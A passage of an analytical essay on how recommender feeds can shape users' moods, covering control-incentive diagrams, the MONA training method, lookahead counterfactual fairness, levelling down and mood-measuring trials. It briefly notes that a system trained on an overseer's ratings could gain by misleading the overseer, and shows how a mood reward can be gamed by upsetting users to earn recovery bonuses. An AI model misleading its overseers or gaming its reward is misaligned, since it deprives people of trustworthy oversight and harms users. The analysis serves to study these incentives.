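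Tuesday's policy can reverse the incentive. If Tuesday's feed will show only neutral items, a calm user yields 0.12 expected clicks and an upset user 0.10. Upsetting someone on Monday then lowers Tuesday's expected clicks from 0.118 to 0.108. Tuesday's mood still has an instrumental control incentive, but now the feed gets more clicks by keeping people calm. The diagram is the same in both cases because it shows only whether an incentive is possible, not its direction or size. Removing the incentive would also remove any commercial reason to keep users calm.

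Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens at 9, 9. If the first digit is 9, the second digit has a control incentive, but if the first is 8, the second makes no difference. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that exist under every policy for the other decisions from those that exist under only some. He proves that neither kind can exist if the single-decision test finds no suitable path when all the other decisions are treated as chance events. For repeated decisions, the diagrams can therefore show that a system lacks an incentive, but not that it has one.

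Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework models sequential decisions using a family of reward functions instead of the usual single fixed one. The system's actions can change which function describes the person. They use this framework to show that existing ways of training a system to follow people's wishes may systematically reward questionable influence over those wishes.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the control criterion to a method for training AI systems on multi-step tasks. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, each decision has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Their method counts only the immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this rating without seeing the outcome. The incentive then extends only to the immediate state, the reward and the rating. They did not study recommenders,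 but the method suggests a way to improve on a myopic feed. If the overseer's rating lowered the value of each outrage item by slightly more than 0.20 clicks, neutral items would be the best choice for upset users too. However, the system could still gain by misleading the overseer.

All these results also depend on which part of a program the person drawing the diagram treats as the system. Carey considers a program that, like the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, uses Q-learning to score each action by the expected future reward. If the diagram treats the whole program as maximising reward, the future state has a control incentive. If it treats only the part that picks the highest score as the decision-maker, the effect on the future becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears, although the program is the same. Pinterest's Q-learning recommender picks videos by similar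 scores. A diagram that stopped at the scores would show no incentive to control the user's mood, even though Pinterest's engineers trained those scores on what people did later in the session.

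## Lookahead counterfactual fairness: judging the state a person ends up in

*Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies counterfactual fairness to a person's state after they have responded to a decision, instead of to the decision itself. For a feed, that state could be the user's mood in the next session.

### Loans that lower credit scores

Much of the research on delayed effects goes back to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). In its simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after defaulting, so a loan raises someone's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank expects a profit only when that chance is above four-fifths. A bank that maximises profit will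 then lend only to people whose scores should rise.

Liu and colleagues tested demographic parity, which means lending to both groups at the same rate, on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. To equalise the rates, the bank lent to so many Black applicants who were likely to default that the group's average score fell. The average did not fall when the bank maximised profit, or when the equal-rate rule applied only to people who would repay. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of these policies lowered the average.

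The model covers a single round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless, but it shows that a rule about decisions can hurt the group it is supposed to protect. Liu and colleagues counted a fall in a group's average score as "active harm", regardless of how the other group fared, whereas Zuo and colleagues measure a gap.

### The definition and a small example

As before, A is the protected attribute, X the recorded facts about a person and U their background causes. Let Y₁ be the person's status now and Y₂ their status after responding to a prediction. The prediction satisfies lookahead counterfactual fairness if, for anyone with X = x and A = a,

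P(Y₂(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y₂(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every status y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The formula is the one for ordinary counterfactual fairness with the later status in place of the decision.

In Zuo and colleagues' small example, X equals one background cause, U₁, and status is Y₁ = X + U₂ + A, where A is either 1 or −1. The prediction, U₁ + U₂, is counterfactually fair because it uses only background causes, which A does not affect. People then increase U₁ and U₂ by 1 each to raise their prediction.

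A person with U₁ = 0.2, U₂ = 0.3 and A = 1 starts with a status of 1.5, which rises to 3.5. If A were −1, their status would start at −0.5 and rise to 1.5. Both versions of the person receive the same prediction and improve by the same amount, so the gap of 2 between them remains.

Zuo and colleagues generalise this example in Theorem 4.1. They conclude that every counterfactually fair predictor violates the lookahead standard if two conditions hold. The person's future background causes must be a function of their present ones and the prediction, and changing the attribute must already change the distribution of their current status. This follows because a counterfactually fair prediction is the same in both worlds, so the person responds identically and ends up with the same background causes in both. Only the attribute still differs, so it produces different statuses.

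That last step also requires that the attribute still matter after people have responded, a condition the theorem does not state. Suppose one group pays a higher interest rate on its debts. If a decision led everyone to pay off their debts, the gap in interest paid between the groups would close even though the rates still differed.

### Training for equal futures

Zuo and colleagues' remedy gives the disadvantaged version of a person more to gain by improving. Let C be the status the person would have had with the other value of the attribute. The predictor is

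p₁C² + p₂C + p₃ + h(U)

where p₂, p₃ and the function h are free to vary, but p₁ must equal 1/(2ηk). Here η is how strongly people respond to predictions, and k is the sum of the squared effects of the background causes on status. In a linear causal model, this choice of p₁ makes the person's status change by exactly C, plus an amount that is the same in both worlds. Someone who starts at Y₁ therefore ends at Y₁ + C plus that amount. In the other world Y₁ and C swap places, so the total is the same.

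In the small example, η is 1 and k is 2, so p₁ is 1/4. The table shows two versions of the formula applied to the same person.

| Predictor | Later status if A = 1 | Later status if A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ + U₂ (counterfactually fair) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| C²/4 + U₁ + U₂ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C²/4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last two predictors both meet the lookahead standard, but the last one leaves the person worse off in both worlds than the counterfactually fair predictor does. The standard considers only the gap between the person's future states in the two worlds, and Zuo and colleagues choose the free parts of the formula to make predictions accurate rather than to improve people's futures.

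They tested the method on 1,000 invented data points and on the law-student survey that Kusner and colleagues used, with sex as the protected attribute and first-year grades as the status. The gap in the table is the average difference in a person's later status between the two worlds.

| Data | Predictor | Mean squared error | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | No fairness rule | 0.036 | 1.296 |
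| Invented | Counterfactually fair | 0.520 | 1.296 |
| Invented | Lookahead | 0.064 | 0 |
| Law school | No fairness rule | 0.393 | 0.026 |
| Law school | Counterfactually fair | 0.496 | 0.026 |
| Law school | Lookahead, with p₁ halved | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| Law school | Lookahead | 0.529 | 0 |

The method closed the gap in both cases but modestly reduced accuracy. However, the law-school gap was already tiny, on a grade scale that runs from −4 to 4. The students' responses were also simulated, with the same response formula that is built into the method. A real institution would have to estimate how people respond, and the gap would close only to the extent that its estimate was accurate.

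Exact equality is hard to reach when the causal model is not linear, so Zuo and colleagues also define a relaxed standard that only requires the gap to shrink. In one non-linear simulation, their method cut the gap by 89%, but its error was 5.298, compared with 0.329 for the counterfactually fair predictor. That predictor also cut the gap, by 14% in this simulation and 36% in another. These reductions are consistent with the theorem, which rules out only exact equality.

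### Fairness over repeated decisions

Later research has also moved from judging decisions to judging outcomes. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* argues that a recommender should treat fairness as a long-term objective because feedback can make a small initial inequality grow. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) cites earlier findings that enforcing fairness at every step can cause harm in the long run.

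In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a lender serving 12,000 men and 12,000 women. A repaid loan made the borrower wealthier, and people applied more often if their group was wealthier or had won more approvals. One version of the lender had to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates. It soon did, but the men had started out wealthier and applied more, and they ended up with four times as many loans per person as the women. The final wealth gap was 1,087, close to the 1,181 left by a lender that only maximised profit. When Palit and colleagues penalised the wealth gap itself, the gap fell to 46.5, and the lender kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

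This is good evidence for measuring outcomes, but the simulation understates the risk of equalizing them. Its borrowers lose no wealth when they default or are refused, so the lender can close the gap only by adding to some people's wealth or withholding gains from others. A feed could also close a gap by making calm people upset.

### Equality by upsetting calm users

In Zuo and colleagues' model, a person's features and background causes can change after a decision, but the protected attribute keeps its value. Mood changes, so to apply the test we must again specify when each mood occurs. We can treat the user's current mood as the protected attribute and their mood in the next session as the outcome.

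Suppose the feed in the two-mood example shows outrage items to a share p of calm users and a share q of upset ones. A calm user's chance of being upset next session is 0.1 + 0.5p, and an upset user's is 0.4 + 0.4q. The lookahead standard requires these to be equal, so

p = 0.6 + 0.8q

Upset users who see only neutral items still have a 0.4 chance of staying upset, and the feed has no items that would lower it. The feed can therefore make upset and calm users equally likely to end up upset only by raising the calm users' chance from 0.1 to 0.4, which requires showing them outrage items 60% of the time. In the long run, 40% of users are upset, compared with 14% under a neutral feed.

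That feed is the gentlest one that meets the standard. The feed that meets the standard and gets the most clicks shows outrage items to every calm user and half of the upset users, and it keeps 60% of users upset.

| Feed | Calm user's chance of being upset next | Upset user's chance | Gap | Upset in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 14% |
| Always outrage | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 75% |
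| Myopic | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 33% |
| Equal, gentlest | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 40% |
| Equal, most clicks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 60% |

The lookahead test does detect a problem with the myopic feed, which keeps upset people upset. Compared with that feed, both equal feeds help upset users but leave calm users worse off. But ranking feeds by the size of the gap would put constant outrage ahead of constant neutral items.

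No feed in this example can meet both standards. A feed that treats calm and upset users alike is counterfactually fair, but it always leaves a gap of at least 0.2. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for people who respond to how an institution classifies them. If the groups behave alike, error rates and the meaning of a decision are the same for each group, but making them behave alike can require attaching different penalties or rewards to the same decision.

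Relaxing the standard does not help. Measured by the chance of being upset, the gap between a calm user and an upset one is 1 today and at most 0.7 next session, so every feed passes. Looking further ahead has much the same effect, because a user's starting mood hardly matters after three sessions. By then the gap is under 0.03 with constant neutral items and under 0.01 with constant outrage, even though the neutral feed upsets far fewer people.

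Like the ordinary test, the lookahead test never compares one feed with another, so it cannot show how much harm a feed does.

### Levelling down

Philosophers call it levelling down when a policy achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods do this because they measure only the disparity between groups. A cancer-screening program, for example, could equalise its detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it serves best. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that helping a disadvantaged group may sometimes leave others worse off, but they object to losses that do nothing for the disadvantaged.

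Compared with a neutral feed, the gentlest equal feed makes calm users four times as likely to become upset and leaves upset users no better off. Taking a scarce good, such as a university place, from one group can at least provide something for another, but nobody can transfer a calm user's mood to an upset user.

The case for equality is also weaker for moods because the two groups contain the same people on different days. In the two-mood example, every user spends the same share of sessions upset in the long run, whichever feed the platform uses. Real people differ, and a platform might reasonably worry about those who are upset most of the time, but that would be a reason to compare people over months rather than moods within a week.

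Levelling down can also happen on real platforms. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta must keep the mix of people who see a housing advert close to the mix of those eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta could comply by showing adverts to fewer people in the better-served group. They ran the same adverts with and without Meta's system and found that it evened out the audience but reached fewer people for the same money. This loss was avoidable, since an alternative that split the advertising budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

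### A limit on harm

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum standards that a system must meet for every group. For a feed, the equivalent would be a limit on the chance that users in any group are upset in their next session.

Suppose the same maximum chance of being upset next applies to everyone. It cannot be lower than 0.4, because the feed can do no better for upset users. At exactly 0.4, upset users must see only neutral items. The feed then gains nothing by upsetting calm users, so a feed that maximises clicks shows everyone neutral items, and 14% of users are upset. If the maximum is 0.5, upsetting people increases clicks again. The feed that gets the most clicks raises the chance to 0.5 for both calm and upset users, so half of all users are upset.

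A limit on the total share of upset users has a different flaw, because it lets all the harm fall on people who are already upset. If the limit is 20%, the feed gets the most clicks by showing outrage items to upset users half the time and never to calm users. This raises an upset user's chance of staying upset from 0.4 to 0.6.

Comparing each user with someone in the same mood who sees only neutral items works better. If the feed may add at most 0.1 to either group's chance of being upset, that chance is at most 0.2 for calm users and 0.5 for upset ones, and no more than 29% of users can be upset in the long run. A stricter limit brings this figure closer to 14%. The neutral feed, which fails the lookahead test, passes this one however strict the limit is.

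Any such limit leaves someone worse off. In an advertising simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a parity rule harmed some users and helped none. Requiring the platform to show as many adverts as before prevented this, but the platform then bore the loss. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), a study of environmental policy, guaranteed the better-off group as much benefit as it would get from a policy that maximised total welfare with a 20% budget. The fair policy then needed a budget of at least 30%, and it left a larger disparity than it would have without the guarantee. A feed would lose clicks. Liu and colleagues suggest capping the institution's loss and doing as much good as possible within that cap. This may be easier for a company to accept, but it protects people only as far as the company can absorb the loss.

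A platform would also have to know how its choices affect later moods. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that learns this kind of effect from records of past decisions and their observed effects, without a formula linking the two. Surveys in the feed could provide such records. The platform would still have to choose a baseline, as with the safe-shift penalties. Neutral items are an easy choice in the example only because the example defines them.

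Equality becomes less harmful when a feed has something better to offer upset people. With the breathing exercise from the earlier variant, an upset user's chance of staying upset falls to 0.2. The feed can then reach equality with 20% of users upset instead of 40%, but it does so by showing calm users the exercise half the time, which irritates them. If calm users saw only neutral items, 11% of users would be upset. An item that lowered an upset user's chance of staying upset to 0.1 would remove the conflict, because the feed could then treat both moods equally well without irritating calm users.

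## Recommenders designed to detect and improve mood

A platform that wanted to offer upset users a breathing exercise would need to know who was upset and whether the exercise helped. Researchers have built many affective recommenders, which use information about people's feelings to select what to show them. Most of this work concerns detecting feelings, and much less of it measures how the recommendations affect those feelings.

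### Matching items to moods

Hasan and Bunescu reviewed 207 papers on affective recommenders and sorted the systems by the kind of feeling they use. Systems that use attitudes, meaning lasting likes and dislikes, usually extract them from written reviews. If someone praises a laptop's weight but complains about its battery, the system can favour laptops with longer battery life. Systems that use emotions look for brief reactions in facial expressions, heart signals, skin conductance or social media posts. One music recommender used typing and mouse clicks, including how long people held down each key.

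Recommenders that use mood often rely on users to report it. The streaming service Deezer lets listeners pick one of six moods for a playlist, and a recipe recommender has people describe their mood with sliders. In a study of fashion recommendations, knowing people's moods improved predictions of what they would like, but knowing their momentary emotions added noise.

A typical system estimates how the user feels, labels each item by its emotional character, and ranks items higher if they suit the user's current mood. It uses mood the way a travel app uses weather when it recommends museums on rainy days.

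Hasan and Bunescu list only seven papers on mood-aware systems. In all six that they describe, mood helps to select the items, and the descriptions mention no check on how people felt afterwards. A partial exception is a music recommender that updates its estimate of a listener's mood from the songs they play, which at least assumes that songs affect mood. The survey does not count how many systems treat mood as a given and how many treat it as something a recommendation can change. The four open problems at the end of the survey include small datasets and muddled terminology, but not the effect of recommendations on mood.

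Matching recommendations to a user's mood can look successful without making the user feel better. In *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (2026), listeners gave higher ratings to songs that a system chose using their reported mood. But a sad listener might rate sad songs highly and still feel worse after an hour of them. The myopic feed in the two-mood example also matches items to moods, and it keeps upset users upset.

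### A feed that tries to help people recover

In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues propose ESMR, a feed that models mood as something its recommendations can change. ESMR normally recommends the video a person is most likely to watch. After three or more days of mostly negative or neutral feelings, a Q-learning program instead selects recommendations intended to help the person recover.

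For the test, Jain and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and 1,000 videos over 30 days, with no live users. They grouped the simulated days by behaviour and gave each group an emotional label.

| Simulated behaviour | Label |
|---|---|
| High interaction, steady viewing | Happy |
| Burst of likes and shares | Excited |
| Passive use, low engagement | Disappointed |
| Much scrolling, little watching | Stressed |
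| No activity | Churned (left the platform) |

The proposal's main weakness is that it labels users as happy because they interact a lot, so a system that makes more users "happy" may only be making them more active. Someone who opened the app briefly and then went out with friends could be labelled disappointed. A neural network predicted the labels with 98.3% accuracy, but the researchers had derived the labels from the same kind of behaviour they gave the network as input, so this figure is no evidence that it could detect feelings.

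To estimate what changes a user's mood, Jain and colleagues used DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that infers a causal graph from data without an experiment. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise, and that the noise does not follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, if watching time affects stress, the part of stress that watching time cannot predict is independent of watching time, but the part of watching time that stress cannot predict still depends on stress. The algorithm uses this asymmetry to infer which variable affects the other.

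The method also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. Bad news that both upset people and kept them watching would break this assumption, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may not fit it. In their graph, longer watching time was among the strongest causes of both stress and happiness the next day. Since the data came from a simulator, the graph describes the simulator's rules and the researchers' labels rather than real people.

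The Q-learning program's reward has three parts:

R = engagement + α · recovery + β · causal improvement

Engagement covers watch time and scrolling. Recovery is a fixed bonus given when a user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. The third part rewards improvements in the variables that appear in the graph as causes of mood. The weights α and β set how much recovery and this third part count.

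Compared with a feed that only predicted engagement, ESMR cut the average number of negative days from 5.22 to 2.14 and reduced engagement by 2.25%. The share of users who swung repeatedly between strong positive and negative states fell from 57.5% to 0.4%. But when Jain and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see which mattered, they reported 14.98 negative days for the full system, seven times the earlier 2.14, and did not explain the difference. On these figures, the emotional part of the reward contributed little, since removing it raised negative days only to 15.45 and made recovery slightly faster.

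### Choosing what to reward

The recovery bonus is also flawed because it deducts nothing when someone becomes upset. Suppose the feed in the two-mood example earned one point each time an upset user became calm. Showing everyone neutral items would earn 0.09 points per session. Showing outrage items to calm users and neutral items to upset ones would earn 0.30, because the feed would keep upsetting people who could then recover. Under this second policy, users would be upset half the time. ESMR limits this problem by letting the Q-learning program choose videos only after several bad days.

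Deducting a point whenever a calm user became upset would not fix the reward, because the gains and losses would cancel out and the total would depend only on the user's first and last moods. A better reward would count every session in which the user is calm. In the example, this favours neutral items.

A company that also wanted clicks would have to decide how many clicks a calm session was worth. In the two-mood example, neutral items become the best choice only if a calm session is worth more than about a third of a click. If it is worth less than about a sixth, the best policy is still to show everyone outrage items, just as it would be if the reward ignored mood.

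In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) tested mood as a reward with real people, in a text-message programme rather than a feed. For 60 days, 1,121 American adults rated their mood from 1 to 9. One group also received tips that a learning program chose to raise those ratings, another received randomly chosen tips, and a third received only the mood questions.

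Depression scores fell by 27% with the learning program, 23% with random tips and 24% with the questions alone. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, though the difference for anxiety came close (p = 0.053). The program learned about each person separately, so it had at most 60 ratings per person to guide its choice among about 20 combinations of topic and time. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that pooling everyone's data might have worked better. A large platform would have far more data, but this trial gives little support to the idea that rewarding a program for better moods is enough to improve them.

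### Randomising every prompt

To reward a system for improving moods, a company needs to know which items improve them. A feed's ordinary records are a poor guide because its choices may depend on how people already feel. Suppose a feed in the two-mood example shows outrage items to 80% of upset users and 20% of calm ones. Of the people who see an outrage item, 75% will be upset in the next session, compared with 15% of those who see a neutral one. The items account for only 46 points of that 60-point gap. The other 14 arise because people who were already upset were more likely to be shown outrage items.

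Mobile health researchers, who study phone apps that encourage exercise or help people cope with stress, avoid this problem with micro-randomised trials. These trials randomly decide whether to send a prompt each time the app could send one, whereas an ordinary trial assigns each person to a treatment once. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) describes how researchers set the probabilities in advance, record each person's situation between prompts, and measure an outcome soon after each decision.

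Earlier prompts may affect how someone feels now, but they do not affect the coin toss that decides whether that person gets the next one. The people who get a prompt and those who do not therefore start, on average, with the same moods and histories, so a later difference between them must come from the prompt or from chance. If the app sends more prompts to upset people, the researchers can correct for this because they know the probability of sending each prompt.

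The quantity they estimate is called the causal excursion effect. For mood, its simplest form is

E[Y(past, 1) − Y(past, 0) | S = s]

Here Y(past, 1) is the mood that would follow a prompt sent now, given whatever random prompts came before, and Y(past, 0) is the mood that would follow if the app sent nothing. S is something known before the decision, such as the person's current mood. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person at one moment, so researchers estimate an average instead, as *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains.

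*Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) emphasises that this average depends on the trial's schedule. If a trial in the two-mood example showed outrage items half the time, the estimated effect of one such item would be to raise the chance of being upset next by 45 percentage points. If it showed them a tenth of the time, more users would be calm, and the estimate would be 48 points.

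In the example, separate estimates for calm and upset users would avoid this problem. They would give all four numbers in the last column of the two-mood table, from which an analyst could calculate how many users any policy would upset in the long run. This works only because the next mood in the example depends on nothing except the current mood and the latest item. On a real platform, an effect might build up over weeks, so researchers would also have to randomly assign whole feeds to different people.

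### Trials that measured mood

*Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention on Rumination* (Bolzenkötter, Neubauer and Koval, 2025) used this design with 91 Australian adults. Eight times a day for ten days, an app randomly gave each person either a three-minute mindfulness recording or a recording of background noise from places such as cafés. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how sad, stressed, anxious, angry and depressed they felt.

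Average negative feeling was 1.2 points lower after the mindfulness recording, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 1.7. That is about an eighth of how much a person's ratings typically varied. Participants knew which recording they had heard, so their expectations may explain some of the difference.

The analysis also accounted for mood carrying over from one prompt to the next. Someone who felt 10 points worse than usual at one prompt tended to feel nearly 4 points worse than usual at the next, about 90 minutes later. If the recording's benefit faded at the same rate, less than half a point would remain by then. Bolzenkötter and colleagues found no sign that the recording changed how long bad moods lasted.

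A larger trial found that the same notifications can raise or lower a person's mood, depending on how they already feel. In *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020) followed 1,565 new doctors for 26 weeks. Each week, an app randomly assigned each doctor to receive notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or none at all. A week of notifications raised mood ratings by 0.19 for doctors who had averaged 3 the week before, but lowered them by 0.12 for those who had averaged 9. The overall effect on mood was slightly negative because most of the doctors were already fairly cheerful. NeCamp and colleagues suggest sending notifications only after a week in which a person's mood rating averaged below 7.

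*Positive effects of brief body exercises on mood* similarly reports that the benefit of short exercises depended on how bad people felt beforehand.

*The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood* (Arévalo Avalos, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed two earlier randomised trials of the texting programme, with 303 and 266 adults. The type of tip made no significant difference to mood ratings. In the first trial, tips sent between 3 and 6 p.m. led to ratings 0.18 points higher than morning tips did, but the second trial did not repeat this result. The programme asked for a rating three hours after each tip, so the difference may have come from the hour at which people answered.

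*Optimizing just-in-time adaptive interventions for interpersonal distress* compared people's distress at the time it triggered a prompt with their distress at the next survey, and found no significant change. Without randomisation, it is hard to tell whether the prompts did nothing or stopped the distress from getting worse.

A social media platform could use the same design, though none of these trials randomised posts in a feed. Each time its ranking selected a particular kind of post, the platform could randomly show or replace it, and occasionally ask people soon afterwards how they felt.

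### Whether platforms should measure mood

Because of implicit conditioning, a feed can respond to users' moods even though the company that runs it cannot count how many people it has upset. Measuring mood openly would let the company or an outside auditor compare ranking rules by how people felt under each one.

A feed that detects mood could also help people in distress. The trial with new doctors suggests that responding to mood can work better than treating everyone alike, although a system that does so would fail a test of counterfactual fairness. But distress is difficult to detect. The 2025 texting trial flagged replies that contained words such as "die" and "kill". Of its 20 alerts, 19 were false, set off by words such as "skills" and "San Diego". In the remaining case, a participant had written about dying, and a researcher checked on them and sent contact details for crisis services.

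The first objection to affective recommenders concerns the data they collect. Many need recordings of faces, bodies or typing, and a daily record of someone's mood could reveal depression to an employer or insurer. Jain and colleagues say that any real use of their system would need consent and user controls. Even with consent, a company could later use the records for something else.

Data that helps a system estimate what calms people also helps it estimate what upsets them. In the two-mood example, a designer could use trial results to find the calmest feed, or combine them with click records to find the far-sighted feed, which gets the most clicks by upsetting people. Better measurements help a system control mood if it already has an incentive to do so. A system rewarded for people's average answers could even gain by driving unhappy users away, because they would stop answering.

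Someone must also decide which moods are good. Grief after a death and anger at an injustice are unpleasant, but a feed that tried to remove them would be intrusive. *Empathic Responding for Digital Interpersonal Emotion Regulation via Content Recommendation* (2024) criticises earlier systems for focusing on cheering people up, and notes that whether a way of handling emotions helps depends heavily on context. Its system recommends empathic posts instead. Platforms could let users choose their goal, as Deezer's listeners do, but an angry person may want to see posts now that won't help them feel the way they want to in an hour.

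A platform can measure moods without optimizing its feed for them. It could survey only a random sample of consenting users and use their answers to compare feeds, while keeping individual answers out of the ranking system. This would reveal much of the harm a feed does while collecting far less sensitive data, and the ranking system would get no new information about any one person's weaknesses. However, the feed could not use the answers to help a particular user in distress.
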